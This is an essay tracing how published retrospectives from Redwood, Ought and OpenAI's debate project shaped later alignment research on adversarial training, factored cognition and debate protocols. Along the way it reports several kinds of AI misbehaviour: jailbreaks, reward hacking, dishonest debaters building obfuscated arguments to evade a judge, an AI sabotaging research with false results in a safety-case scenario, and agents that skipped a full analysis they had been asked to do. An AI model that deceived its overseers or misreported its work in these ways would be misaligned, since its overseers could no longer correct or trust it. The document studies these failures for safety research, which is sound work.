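Redwood's candour also exposed it to criticism. In March 2023 a group of anonymous critics, including two technical safety researchers, published a long assessment of Redwood that quoted its admission that the project had fallen well short and called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs. The best image classifiers still misclassified more than half of the pictures in a standard test when attackers altered them almost imperceptibly, and Redwood had attempted a harder problem, in which attackers could write whatever they liked. The critics thought that reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists could have saved considerable time and money. They also questioned whether Redwood's output justified its grants.

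Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that people can tell such a story about any ambitious project after it fails. Colleagues had warned him that several of his own most successful projects would predictably fail. He defended Redwood's choice of problem and blamed its execution. But he thought it had been a mistake to combine two ambitious goals, unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that only people could apply. Since Redwood cared mainly about the attacks, he thought it should have started with the simplest possible definition of failure.

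Steinhardt, who had also advised on the simpler tasks that Redwood announced in the retrospective, said the team stopped working on them after several months with less progress than it wanted. He thought it should have stopped after one or two. He said the team had lost a few weeks to a problem equivalent to one specialists already knew, and he believed Redwood had since come to take related literature more seriously. The critics replied that they had not meant to attack the choice of problem, and promised to clarify the post.

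Another commenter said the critics had picked the wrong comparison, because the closest earlier work was on text. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already trained models on examples that people had written to fool them. Someone who had worked on Redwood's project agreed, but added that fooling Meta's sentiment model had taken about ten minutes of experimenting by hand, whereas fooling Redwood's classifier had required the software.

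The participants drew different lessons from the same failure. The critics recommended reading more before starting a project. Steinhardt recommended choosing equally ambitious problems and abandoning unpromising approaches sooner, and he worried that deferring too much to accepted opinion would have prevented good work. The exchange could have made a research director more cautious or less cautious. The retrospective gave the critics evidence, but their argument relied on the wider literature, and they could have made most of it from the paper alone.

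### On the reading list

Courses may be the least visible way for a retrospective to affect research, because they reach people before they have chosen a topic. In *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, a unit in an introductory course, BlueDot Impact lists both the announcement and the retrospective as optional reading and advises students to use the retrospective "to help critique" this kind of adversarial training as an alignment technique.

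The course's use of the post is slightly odd, because Redwood blamed its own execution and remained optimistic about adversarial training. A student who read the post closely would learn this, but one who remembered only the course's description might conclude that Redwood had shown the technique doesn't work. That student could easily choose another subject and never publish the reason. Enrolment figures don't measure how many people saw the post, because it was optional reading.

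### Later research on robustness

FAR AI, a safety nonprofit founded in 2022, set out its plans for dealing with vulnerable models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The post cites Ziegler and colleagues as evidence that large language models remain exploitable after considerable adversarial training. It is also one of eleven posts that LessWrong lists as linking to the retrospective.

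FAR AI cited Redwood in support of a broad claim about whether general-purpose systems might escape the weaknesses of narrow ones. Redwood's small classifier is poor evidence on that question, because it often failed through not understanding the text. FAR AI's argument rested mostly on other evidence. Its own researchers had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train the program. FAR AI was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work when some of the models involved could be fooled, because many people had already tried to make models robust, with only modest success. The Redwood citation was therefore a mention, since FAR AI's case would be almost as strong without it.

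Other researchers tried to avoid searching for bad inputs. In latent adversarial training, the attacker instead searches a model's internal activity for states that would make it misbehave. Ziegler and colleagues had called for something similar, and used a contrived example to explain why. In the example, a model misbehaves whenever a certain scrambling function turns its input into a number beginning with 80 zeros. An attacker who inspected the model might discover this rule but still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. But Evan Hubinger had already written about relaxing the attacker's task in this way in 2019, so later work on the idea may not have been influenced by Redwood. When Open Philanthropy recommended $45,000 for a project on latent adversarial training led by Stephen Casper, it gave no reason beyond its general interest in risks from advanced AI.

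*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) matched Redwood's advice more closely. The researchers, three of whom worked at Anthropic, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. They tried to stop models from doing just one thing, helping a user make a bomb. They counted an answer as a failure only if it gave workable instructions that went well beyond Wikipedia, which excluded the vague, borderline cases that had troubled Redwood. They called what they were looking for "competent failures".

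Every defence they tested had at least one weakness, including their own, a classifier that read the whole conversation. Adversarial training worked well against attacks resembling the training examples, but all three adversarially trained models failed against a different style of request. Redwood had suspected much the same of its own classifier.

The resemblance to Redwood's advice doesn't establish influence. Wang and colleagues said they focused narrowly because an easier version of a problem can be instructive, which is a common research strategy. At least one of them, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, also had another way of learning from Redwood, because he had commented on a draft of the 2022 paper. John Schulman and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had also commented on it. Staff moves would have spread the lessons further. By the critics' count, about ten people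 had left Redwood by March 2023, and Ziegler later went to Anthropic. His co-author Buck Shlegeris stayed at Redwood, where he gave Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI the criticisms that Kwa wished he had heard earlier. Redwood itself dropped adversarial training and turned first to interpretability and later to control.

The clearest use of the retrospective by another organization came more than two years after publication, in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for researchers seeking grants in technical AI safety. In the section on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy said it was more likely to fund work on competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. It recommended Ziegler's argument that catastrophes should "require competence" as an explanation, and cited Wang and colleagues as an example of such research. A separate section on jailbreaks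 made the focus on competent violations a condition of eligibility. Open Philanthropy's own reason there was that incompetent failures should become rarer anyway as developers make their models more capable, an argument Redwood had made in 2022.

Open Philanthropy did not share Redwood's optimism about adversarial training. In its guide, it started from the view that the method generalises poorly in large language models and damages their other abilities, and it asked for new ideas instead. It kept the retrospective's advice about choosing a task but rejected the technique that the advice was meant to make work.

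This barely qualifies as a stated reason. Open Philanthropy used the retrospective to justify a preference about how researchers should design their projects, but there is no sign that it chose the subject because of Redwood. The guide covered 21 research areas and linked to hundreds of papers and posts, according to Peter Favaloro, who shared it on the Alignment Forum. Open Philanthropy also had other ways to learn the lesson. Ziegler had explained it on Filan's podcast a month before the retrospective appeared, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had given feedback on the retrospective before publication. No public evidence shows that any applicant, funder or research group would have decided differently if Redwood had not written the retrospective.

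## Ought's experiments on factored cognition

Ought was open about the flaws in its experiments and released much of its data, but it never published a full retrospective explaining why it stopped running them. Andreas Stuhlmüller founded the nonprofit to make AI useful for questions whose answers are hard to check. In 2018 and 2019, it tested whether groups of people could answer such questions by splitting them into small pieces, then moved on to building software. OpenAI and Anthropic later tried similar methods with language models.

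### Splitting up a question

Suppose someone wants to know whether a critic liked a film, but nobody may read more than one paragraph of the review. Anna gets the question but none of the text. She asks what the critic thought of the acting and what he thought of the ending. Ben sees only the paragraph about the cast and answers the first question. Carla gets the second, but the passage about the ending is longer than one paragraph, so she splits her question in two and passes the halves on. Anna learns from the replies that the critic admired the acting and loved the ending, so she answers yes.

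Factored cognition means breaking a hard question into small pieces of work. It matters for alignment because Paul Christiano and others proposed training AI systems on such pieces. A person who can't check a powerful system's answer to a hard question might still be able to check each piece. The proposal depends on being able to divide hard questions this way without much loss. If systems built this way turned out much less capable than others, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models differently.

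### Experiments with people

In July 2018 Ought said it had run only informal tests with one user at a time (Ought, 2018). By the end of the year, it had held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations (Ought, 2018). Participants mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. A question that took one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

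That autumn Ought also ran a relay experiment, in which 103 programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each had ten minutes to read the previous players' notes and code and add something. They started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

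When a reader asked what this implied for the larger scientific question, Ben Goldhaber replied that he didn't think there was "much to conclude". The choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault, and some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and asked them to judge answers instead, since judging is often easier. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new design. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about an album review. Two experts had read the whole review, but one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question also produced two competing answers, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

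The chains of questions grew very long. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies only suited this game's rules. Ought concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on designing better ones, and acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

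### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought published its most careful study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. Ought employees read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each one, choosing claims whose truth or falsehood they were at least 90% sure of. They then built an argument for each claim. In the longest version, a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

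Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated from that evidence how likely the subclaim was to be true. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner. Ought analysed arguments about 49 reviews and collected 2,722 judgments, and at least four people judged each step.

Ought accepted a claim only if all of its steps held up:

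$$\text{accept the claim if } \min_{s} Q_p(s) > t$$

Here Q<sub>p</sub>(s) is the p-th percentile of the probabilities that judges gave for step s, and t is the pass mark. If p is very low, one sceptical judge can get an entire argument rejected. Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it looked for values of p and t for which more than 80% of the accepted claims were true.

When judges saw only the claim and no evidence, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best settings, Ought's rule accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 true claims. But these settings let the most sceptical judge decide almost everything, and Ought had picked them after seeing the data. When the rule used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

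Ought called the method "brittle" because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show that splitting an argument further helped. A shorter version, in which quotes supported the main claim directly, did almost as well, accepting nine true claims and two false ones. This gap is serious because the case for factored cognition depends on being able to tackle harder questions by splitting them into more pieces.

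One failure involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but the critic meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, for example from a mention that one character had finished college, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal. True claims failed for a similar reason. A critic may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence.

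Ought listed many flaws in its experiment's design. For example, the employees who wrote the claims knew what the experiment was for, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought proposed remedies and hoped eventually to test arguments five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books.

### Whether Ought wrote a retrospective

Ought published no such tests. It had ended these experiments at the end of 2019, although it announced $3.8 million in new donations in February 2020 (Ought, 2020). That October, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced Elicit, initially a forecasting tool. The post described factored cognition as one of several "yet unproven" approaches that might be needed later, and gave no reason for ending the experiments with people.

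Elicit soon became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. In *Elicit*, a plan from April 2022, Ought said it was training language models by supervising their reasoning instead of only their results. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, with $9 million in funding and most of Ought's staff. Ought (2023) expected to do very little itself for the next few years.

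Ought's *Updates*, an index of its posts from 2018 to 2023, lists no retrospective on the human experiments. The closest thing is part of an answer Stuhlmüller gave when Ought took questions on the EA Forum in August 2022 and someone asked why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. One of his reasons was that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether the task was too complicated or factored cognition didn't work. The findings seemed heavily dependent on the task and "unlikely to hold up in future deployment scenarios". With a real product, Ought had a better idea of which research would be useful.

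In a few sentences, he covered what Ought had tried, what went wrong and what it did next, but he didn't go through the individual studies. This summary was one of several reasons he gave in a long reply about something else, more than two years after the last experiment. It is useful as a partial retrospective, but few people looking for one would have found it.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) to ask whether it was the final report. He said the results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Two years later, his was still the only comment on the post.

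### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI's alignment team used decomposition to summarise whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split each book into chunks, had a version of GPT-3 summarise each chunk, then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those in turn. People who hadn't read the book could then judge a summary by comparing it with the shorter texts it came from. Without decomposition, each example of this feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect. About 5% of the summaries were as good as human ones, though the model often left out important details or misunderstood the broader context.

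"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" has the clearest link to Ought's difficulties. Wu and colleagues credited the general approach to proposals by Christiano, Jan Leike and others, but they cited Ought when they wrote that it "remains an open question" how far natural tasks can be decomposed. They chose a task that largely avoided this question, since a simple program can cut a book into chunks and nobody has to think of good subquestions, one of the things Ought's participants had struggled with. They also gave the model summaries of earlier passages along with each new one, because a late chapter might make no sense on its own.

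Wu and colleagues cite Ought but don't present either choice as a response to its experience. Both look like sensible responses, but the team could have made the same choices without Ought, since anyone trying to summarise a novel would soon notice that later chapters depend on earlier ones. The citation therefore doesn't establish that Ought's experience changed their research.

OpenAI's researchers also hardly needed Ought's reports. Jeff Wu had helped Ought train a language model, and Long Ouyang had given regular feedback on its experiments. Two more of the seven authors, Christiano and Nisan Stiennon, had donated to Ought, and Christiano had helped devise one of the strategies for its judges. OpenAI staff had also taken part in the experiments. William Saunders, who led Ought's machine learning projects and worked on the study of arguments, later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Redwood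 Research had a link to Ought too, through Buck Shlegeris, who had suggested the original idea for the relay.

### Later work with models

Anthropic's researchers split questions for a different reason. Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model break a question into subquestions, answer each without seeing the original question, and combine the answers. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

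The split-up version was less accurate than ordinary reasoning, with 81.8% of answers correct against 86.0%, but its reasoning was a better guide to how the model reached its answers. When the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user's suggested answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for ordinary reasoning. Inserting mistakes into the split-up reasoning changed the final answer about a third of the time, against a tenth for ordinary reasoning, which suggests the model relied on it. Isolation helped here by hiding the misleading hint, although in Ought's experiments it had misled judges by hiding context they needed.

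Radhakrishnan and colleagues cited earlier work on language models when introducing the technique, and justified it with recent evidence that models' written reasoning can be misleading. In 2022, Stuhlmüller had named one of them, Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, as someone interested in working on factored cognition. Ought's idea had therefore probably reached at least one member of the team, but there is no sign that its difficulties shaped the experiment.

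Ought's researchers also replaced people with models. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a way to build systems that answer questions about science. A developer starts with a trivial way of splitting the task, compares the results with known answers and finds the step that went wrong, then breaks up only that step and tries again. This fits Ought's 2019 conclusion that a few people should concentrate on designing strategies, but it isn't evidence that other groups learned from Ought's experiments.

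By 2026 Elicit was splitting research tasks among AI agents. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described a research agent that writes a short program directing other agents, for instance to screen a large set of papers and then extract data from each. To explain why this was needed, he cited a recent test in which AI models had to analyse about 100 papers on the risks of a cancer drug. When his team asked how many they had read, models replied that they hadn't done the full analysis. A program that sends out every paper in turn prevents this.

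Stuhlmüller thought Anthropic had recently released a similar feature, but said he hadn't followed it closely and did not credit Ought for it. He considered it an open question whether people should mainly check an AI system's reasoning or its results. He joked that Ought had favoured checking the reasoning "when we were young and naive", though he thought the original argument for it had largely held up.

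### Better models as a rival explanation

Ought switched from people to machines in its experiments mostly because language models improved. It had always intended to do so. In 2019 it said that it was experimenting mainly with people because machine learning was not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, and that it would automate their work over time. An early system built on GPT-2 answered only about 30% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, and on estimation problems the model's way of splitting the question matched a person's only 15% of the time.

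GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and OpenAI's book project used it. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Stuhlmüller said that if Ought had had models like that in 2017, it could have run the same experiments on them instead of on people. In *Planning is unsolved*, Elicit similarly says that so few people have studied how to check reasoning processes because models only recently became good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had good reason to try decomposition with their models even if Ought had published nothing about its difficulties.

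Better models were only part of the reason Ought turned to a product. Stuhlmüller gave the fragile findings as another reason, and his co-founder Jungwon Byun told Latent Space that a product seemed a more direct way to affect people's lives than publishing research for others to use. The disappointing experiments probably influenced Ought's plans. For other groups, the only evidence of influence is a mention in one paper, some of whose authors had followed Ought's experiments from the inside.

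## The obstacle reported by OpenAI's debate project

Ought never worked out whether its tasks or its method had caused its difficulties. OpenAI's debate project, which also relied on splitting up hard questions, described its problem much more precisely. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described one kind of argument that defeats the method and explained how to construct it. Researchers at other institutions later designed a new form of debate to deal with this kind of argument, though one of them had helped invent debate at OpenAI.

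### How debate should work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems improve by playing against each other. If telling a lie is harder than refuting one, honesty should be the winning strategy.

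*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a long computer program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The system defends the function by tracing what it does, and the opponent objects to a step that uses a library of ready-made code. The system cites the library's documentation, but the opponent replies that the installed version works differently. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the whole program.

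Narrowing a dispute like this can save a lot of work. If each round halves the part of the argument still in question, 20 rounds are enough to reduce a million steps to one. But the critic has to know which half contains the mistake. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proof of how powerful debate could be assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know which half that was.

### A mistake that nobody can find

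Daniel Filan interviewed Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, about debate on his podcast, AXRP (2021), a few months after the report. She and Christiano had people play the debaters and the judge, using physics problems. They picked judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the team let opponents question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, and point out any inconsistency.

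The team found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

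Their report also contains a purely logical version, which shows how quickly a mistake can get lost. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim P. She picks a statement B that, as far as anyone knows, is as likely to be true as false, and replaces P with two new claims:

$$B \to P \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \to P) \to P$$

Together these imply P. Since P is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if B is true and the second if B is false. If P had been true, both would have been true. The debater can split each of the two claims again in the same way, using new statements in place of B, and exactly one of the resulting four claims will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the one false claim.

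Now suppose the judge has time to check ten claims chosen at random. With n claims and k checks, the chance of finding the mistake is

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{10}{1024} \approx 1\%$$

The judge would have to check 512 claims to have an even chance of finding the mistake. If the debater keeps splitting for 20 rounds, there are over a million claims, and a judge who checks ten of them will find the mistake in about one of every 100,000 debates.

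The judge also learns almost nothing from finding no mistake. A judge who was initially 50% sure that the argument contained a mistake would still be 49.8% sure after ten claims turned out to be true. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

Random checks work much better on arguments that can survive a few mistakes. If a conclusion fails only when at least a fifth of the claims are false, then whenever it fails, ten random checks will find a false claim at least 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust debate only when the argument was small enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They believed that such arguments could not justify many important decisions.

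The debaters in the experiments looked for a natural-sounding claim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, argued for it, and repeated the process. They did not need formal logic to do this. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Barnes and Christiano showed parts of two honest arguments, each with around 30 steps, in which the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%.

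Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when playing well required too much computation, and Barnes and Christiano did not claim to have discovered this general problem. Their new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose. They suggested continuing with theory or machine learning experiments instead of experiments with human debaters. They were also looking at ways to trust what a model had learned from data without making it argue for every step. Their report therefore qualifies as a retrospective, although most of it covers one technical problem.

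### From open question to main target

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, proposed a version of debate in which the honest debater never has to search blindly. One system writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that a person could check. The other picks a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. Under certain assumptions, the honest side can always win with little more computation than the task requires, even if its opponent uses far more. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

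The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. A system that wrote software would have to explain every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

In 2023 the team mentioned obfuscated arguments only in its paper's closing list of open problems. It asked whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy even when the full argument was too long to write out. The main reason it gave for the work was that the 2018 proposal required the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. Any reader of that proposal could have noticed this without the 2020 report. In the later paper on prover-estimator debate, however, Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors describe the 2023 design as a way to avoid obfuscation. Anyone who relied on that description would overestimate the 2020 report's influence on the 2023 paper.

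The problem became more prominent in June 2024 with *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research. The post formally defines an obfuscated argument and explores one possible remedy, in which the second debater gives the first related problems whose answers it has secretly planted. If the first debater can't solve these, it probably can't solve the original problems either. The remedy worked in some examples and failed in others.

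### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the critic no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge. In each round Alice receives

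$$w \, a \, (z - \hat{p})$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p̂ is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion. The value of z is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not, according to a random draw from Bob's own estimates for its subclaims or, in the last round, a human judgement. Alice's verdict a is +1 if she called Bob's estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The weight w grows with each round, so that if Bob lies early on and Alice catches him later, she gains more than she lost before.

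Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also saying that exactly one is false, so he doesn't have to accept the answer. If Alice calls Bob's estimate for a subclaim too low and a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her average gain is zero whether she calls the estimate too low or too high, so she can't come out ahead on average unless she finds a mistake in Bob's estimates. Under the old rules, Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the false subclaim.

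Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two assumptions to show that an honest Alice does well. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of studies have found a drug effective. A majority would still favour the drug unless a quarter of the positive studies were wrong, so ρ is 4.

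With d rounds of splitting, they prove that an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. Against any Alice, honest or not, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering almost every question correctly. If her argument isn't stable, she may lose even when she is right. This makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false answers.

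Prover-estimator debate improves efficiency much more for conclusions with a lot of partly independent evidence than for long proofs in which every step matters. A critic who picks one of q subclaims at random in each of d rounds may need about q<sup>d</sup> debates to catch one mistake. Training with prover-estimator debate needs about ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to get a useful signal. For ten subclaims, five rounds and the stability of the drug example, this cuts the number from 100,000 to about 1,000. In the logical example above, though, one false claim of the two overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 2 and ten rounds still require about 1,024 debates.

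Bob may also need a lot of computation. The proof's bound on his computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is about a billion when there are ten.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The paper thanks Barnes for probing the stability requirement. She was impressed by the mathematics when the protocol first appeared, but did not think it solved the examples in her original report.

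This paper, unlike the 2023 one, has the obstacle in its title. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cited the 2020 report for identifying the problem and as evidence that it arises naturally in experiments. They presented their new protocol as a way to mitigate the problem, so the obstacle was a stated reason for their work.

### UK AISI's agenda

UK AISI planned its research around the same obstacle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI system does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

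Their three main assumptions are that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, that the systems don't hold back better strategies during training, and that human judgements are reliable enough. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way.

In its alignment team's research agenda, also from May 2025, UK AISI wrote that, in theory, obfuscated arguments should keep debate from achieving approximate honesty. It asked researchers to look for better protocols and to build a dataset showing whether such arguments "actually emerge as predicted". It also cited the discovery of the problem as an example of experiments exposing the limits of an alignment method, and expected to need more experiments. The 2020 report thus supported both UK AISI's choice of topic and its view of how to do research.

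Five of the research areas UK AISI published for its grant programme, the Alignment Project, link to the report. One of them, *Computational Complexity Theory*, calls for guarantees and impossibility results for this kind of supervision. Applicants who had never worked on debate could therefore come across the obstacle while looking for a research topic.

### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments have given debate some support. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained language models on maths problems with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to raise the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the judge's scores.

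*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues its case without an opponent. Debate did better on code, logic and maths once the judge was capable enough.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

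These experiments measured accuracy or looked at incentives, so they don't establish how often a capable dishonest debater could find an obfuscated argument. The original evidence is also limited. A reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether they had checked if other experts could find the mistakes in the debates. The answer was that they had not done so systematically, and that people might be worse than models at constructing such arguments.

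### How independent the later work was

The report's apparent influence on Google DeepMind and UK AISI depends heavily on Irving. He was the lead author of the 2018 proposal at OpenAI and gave feedback on drafts of the 2020 report. He knew about the theoretical problem before the report, and about the new evidence before publication. He then co-wrote the 2023 paper at Google DeepMind, and the 2025 protocol and the safety case at UK AISI. It would therefore be misleading to count the two institutions as separate groups that learned from OpenAI.

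The publication may have mattered more to people who hadn't been at OpenAI, but the evidence for this is at most two mentions. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* links to the publication. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, whose group also studied debate, credited Barnes among several sources of the group's agenda but gave the 2018 proposal the most prominence.

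The most independent case is *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), in which three MIT researchers, Chen, Kalai and Xi, designed protocols with only one AI system. They cited the 2020 report when discussing debate's limitations, but avoided debate mainly for other reasons. They doubted that two systems would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful. One of their methods lets a judge rely on spot checks when a conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. This resembles Barnes and Christiano's distinction between fragile and robust arguments, but the paper does not credit them with the idea. Chen and colleagues took another requirement, that a protocol must work even if human judgement is a black box, partly from UK AISI.

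In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski of MIRI also looked for a different basis for debate. The usual case for debate assumes factored cognition, meaning that an answer can be broken into small steps that a person can check. Demski instead assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. In his version, a debater gains one point for a convincing objection and loses two if the opponent convincingly refutes it, so conceding is often better than lying. He roughly estimated that this would work only if lying were more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

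An obfuscated argument also has a defeater, the false step, but neither debater can find it. Demski's approach therefore doesn't remove the obstacle, and he recognised that much depended on how hard it was to expose a lie. In a later edit to the essay, he conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring system. He didn't mention the 2020 report, so there is no good evidence that he was responding to it.

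### Why this report spread further

LessWrong lists about 40 posts that link to the 2020 report, compared with eleven for Redwood's retrospective on adversarial training. The debate report has had almost two more years to collect links, but its content probably helped too. A theorist who had never seen one of OpenAI's debates could read the definition of an obfuscated argument, understand why random checks fail and start looking for a better protocol. The theorist would also have a clear test of success, which was that an honest debater should be able to win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. MIRI's report that a secret project had largely failed gave readers no similar problem to work on.

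However, this is only one case, and Irving's commitment to debate is another good explanation for the attention. The problem also suited complexity theorists, who already studied how a weak judge could check the work of a powerful but untrustworthy computer. An equally precise problem about choosing contractors or managing software might have attracted no researchers.

Researchers can also take up a precisely stated problem before there is much evidence for it. In 2025, theorists were trying to prove that a protocol could overcome obfuscated arguments while UK AISI was still asking whether such arguments would be a problem in practice.

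The 2020 report clearly counts as a stated reason, because the designers of prover-estimator debate and UK AISI both named the obstacle when explaining their choice of research. The evidence that the report changed anyone's decision is much weaker. Irving could have pursued the same problem even if OpenAI had published nothing, and there is no record of a group that didn't involve him choosing a project because of the report.

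## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler tool had outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task. The team decided to do less research on SAEs, and it suspected that the whole field had invested too heavily in them. This was a big change from an earlier progress update, which had described the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

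### Two ways to read a model's activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. An SAE tries to rewrite the list as the sum of a few meaningful parts:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

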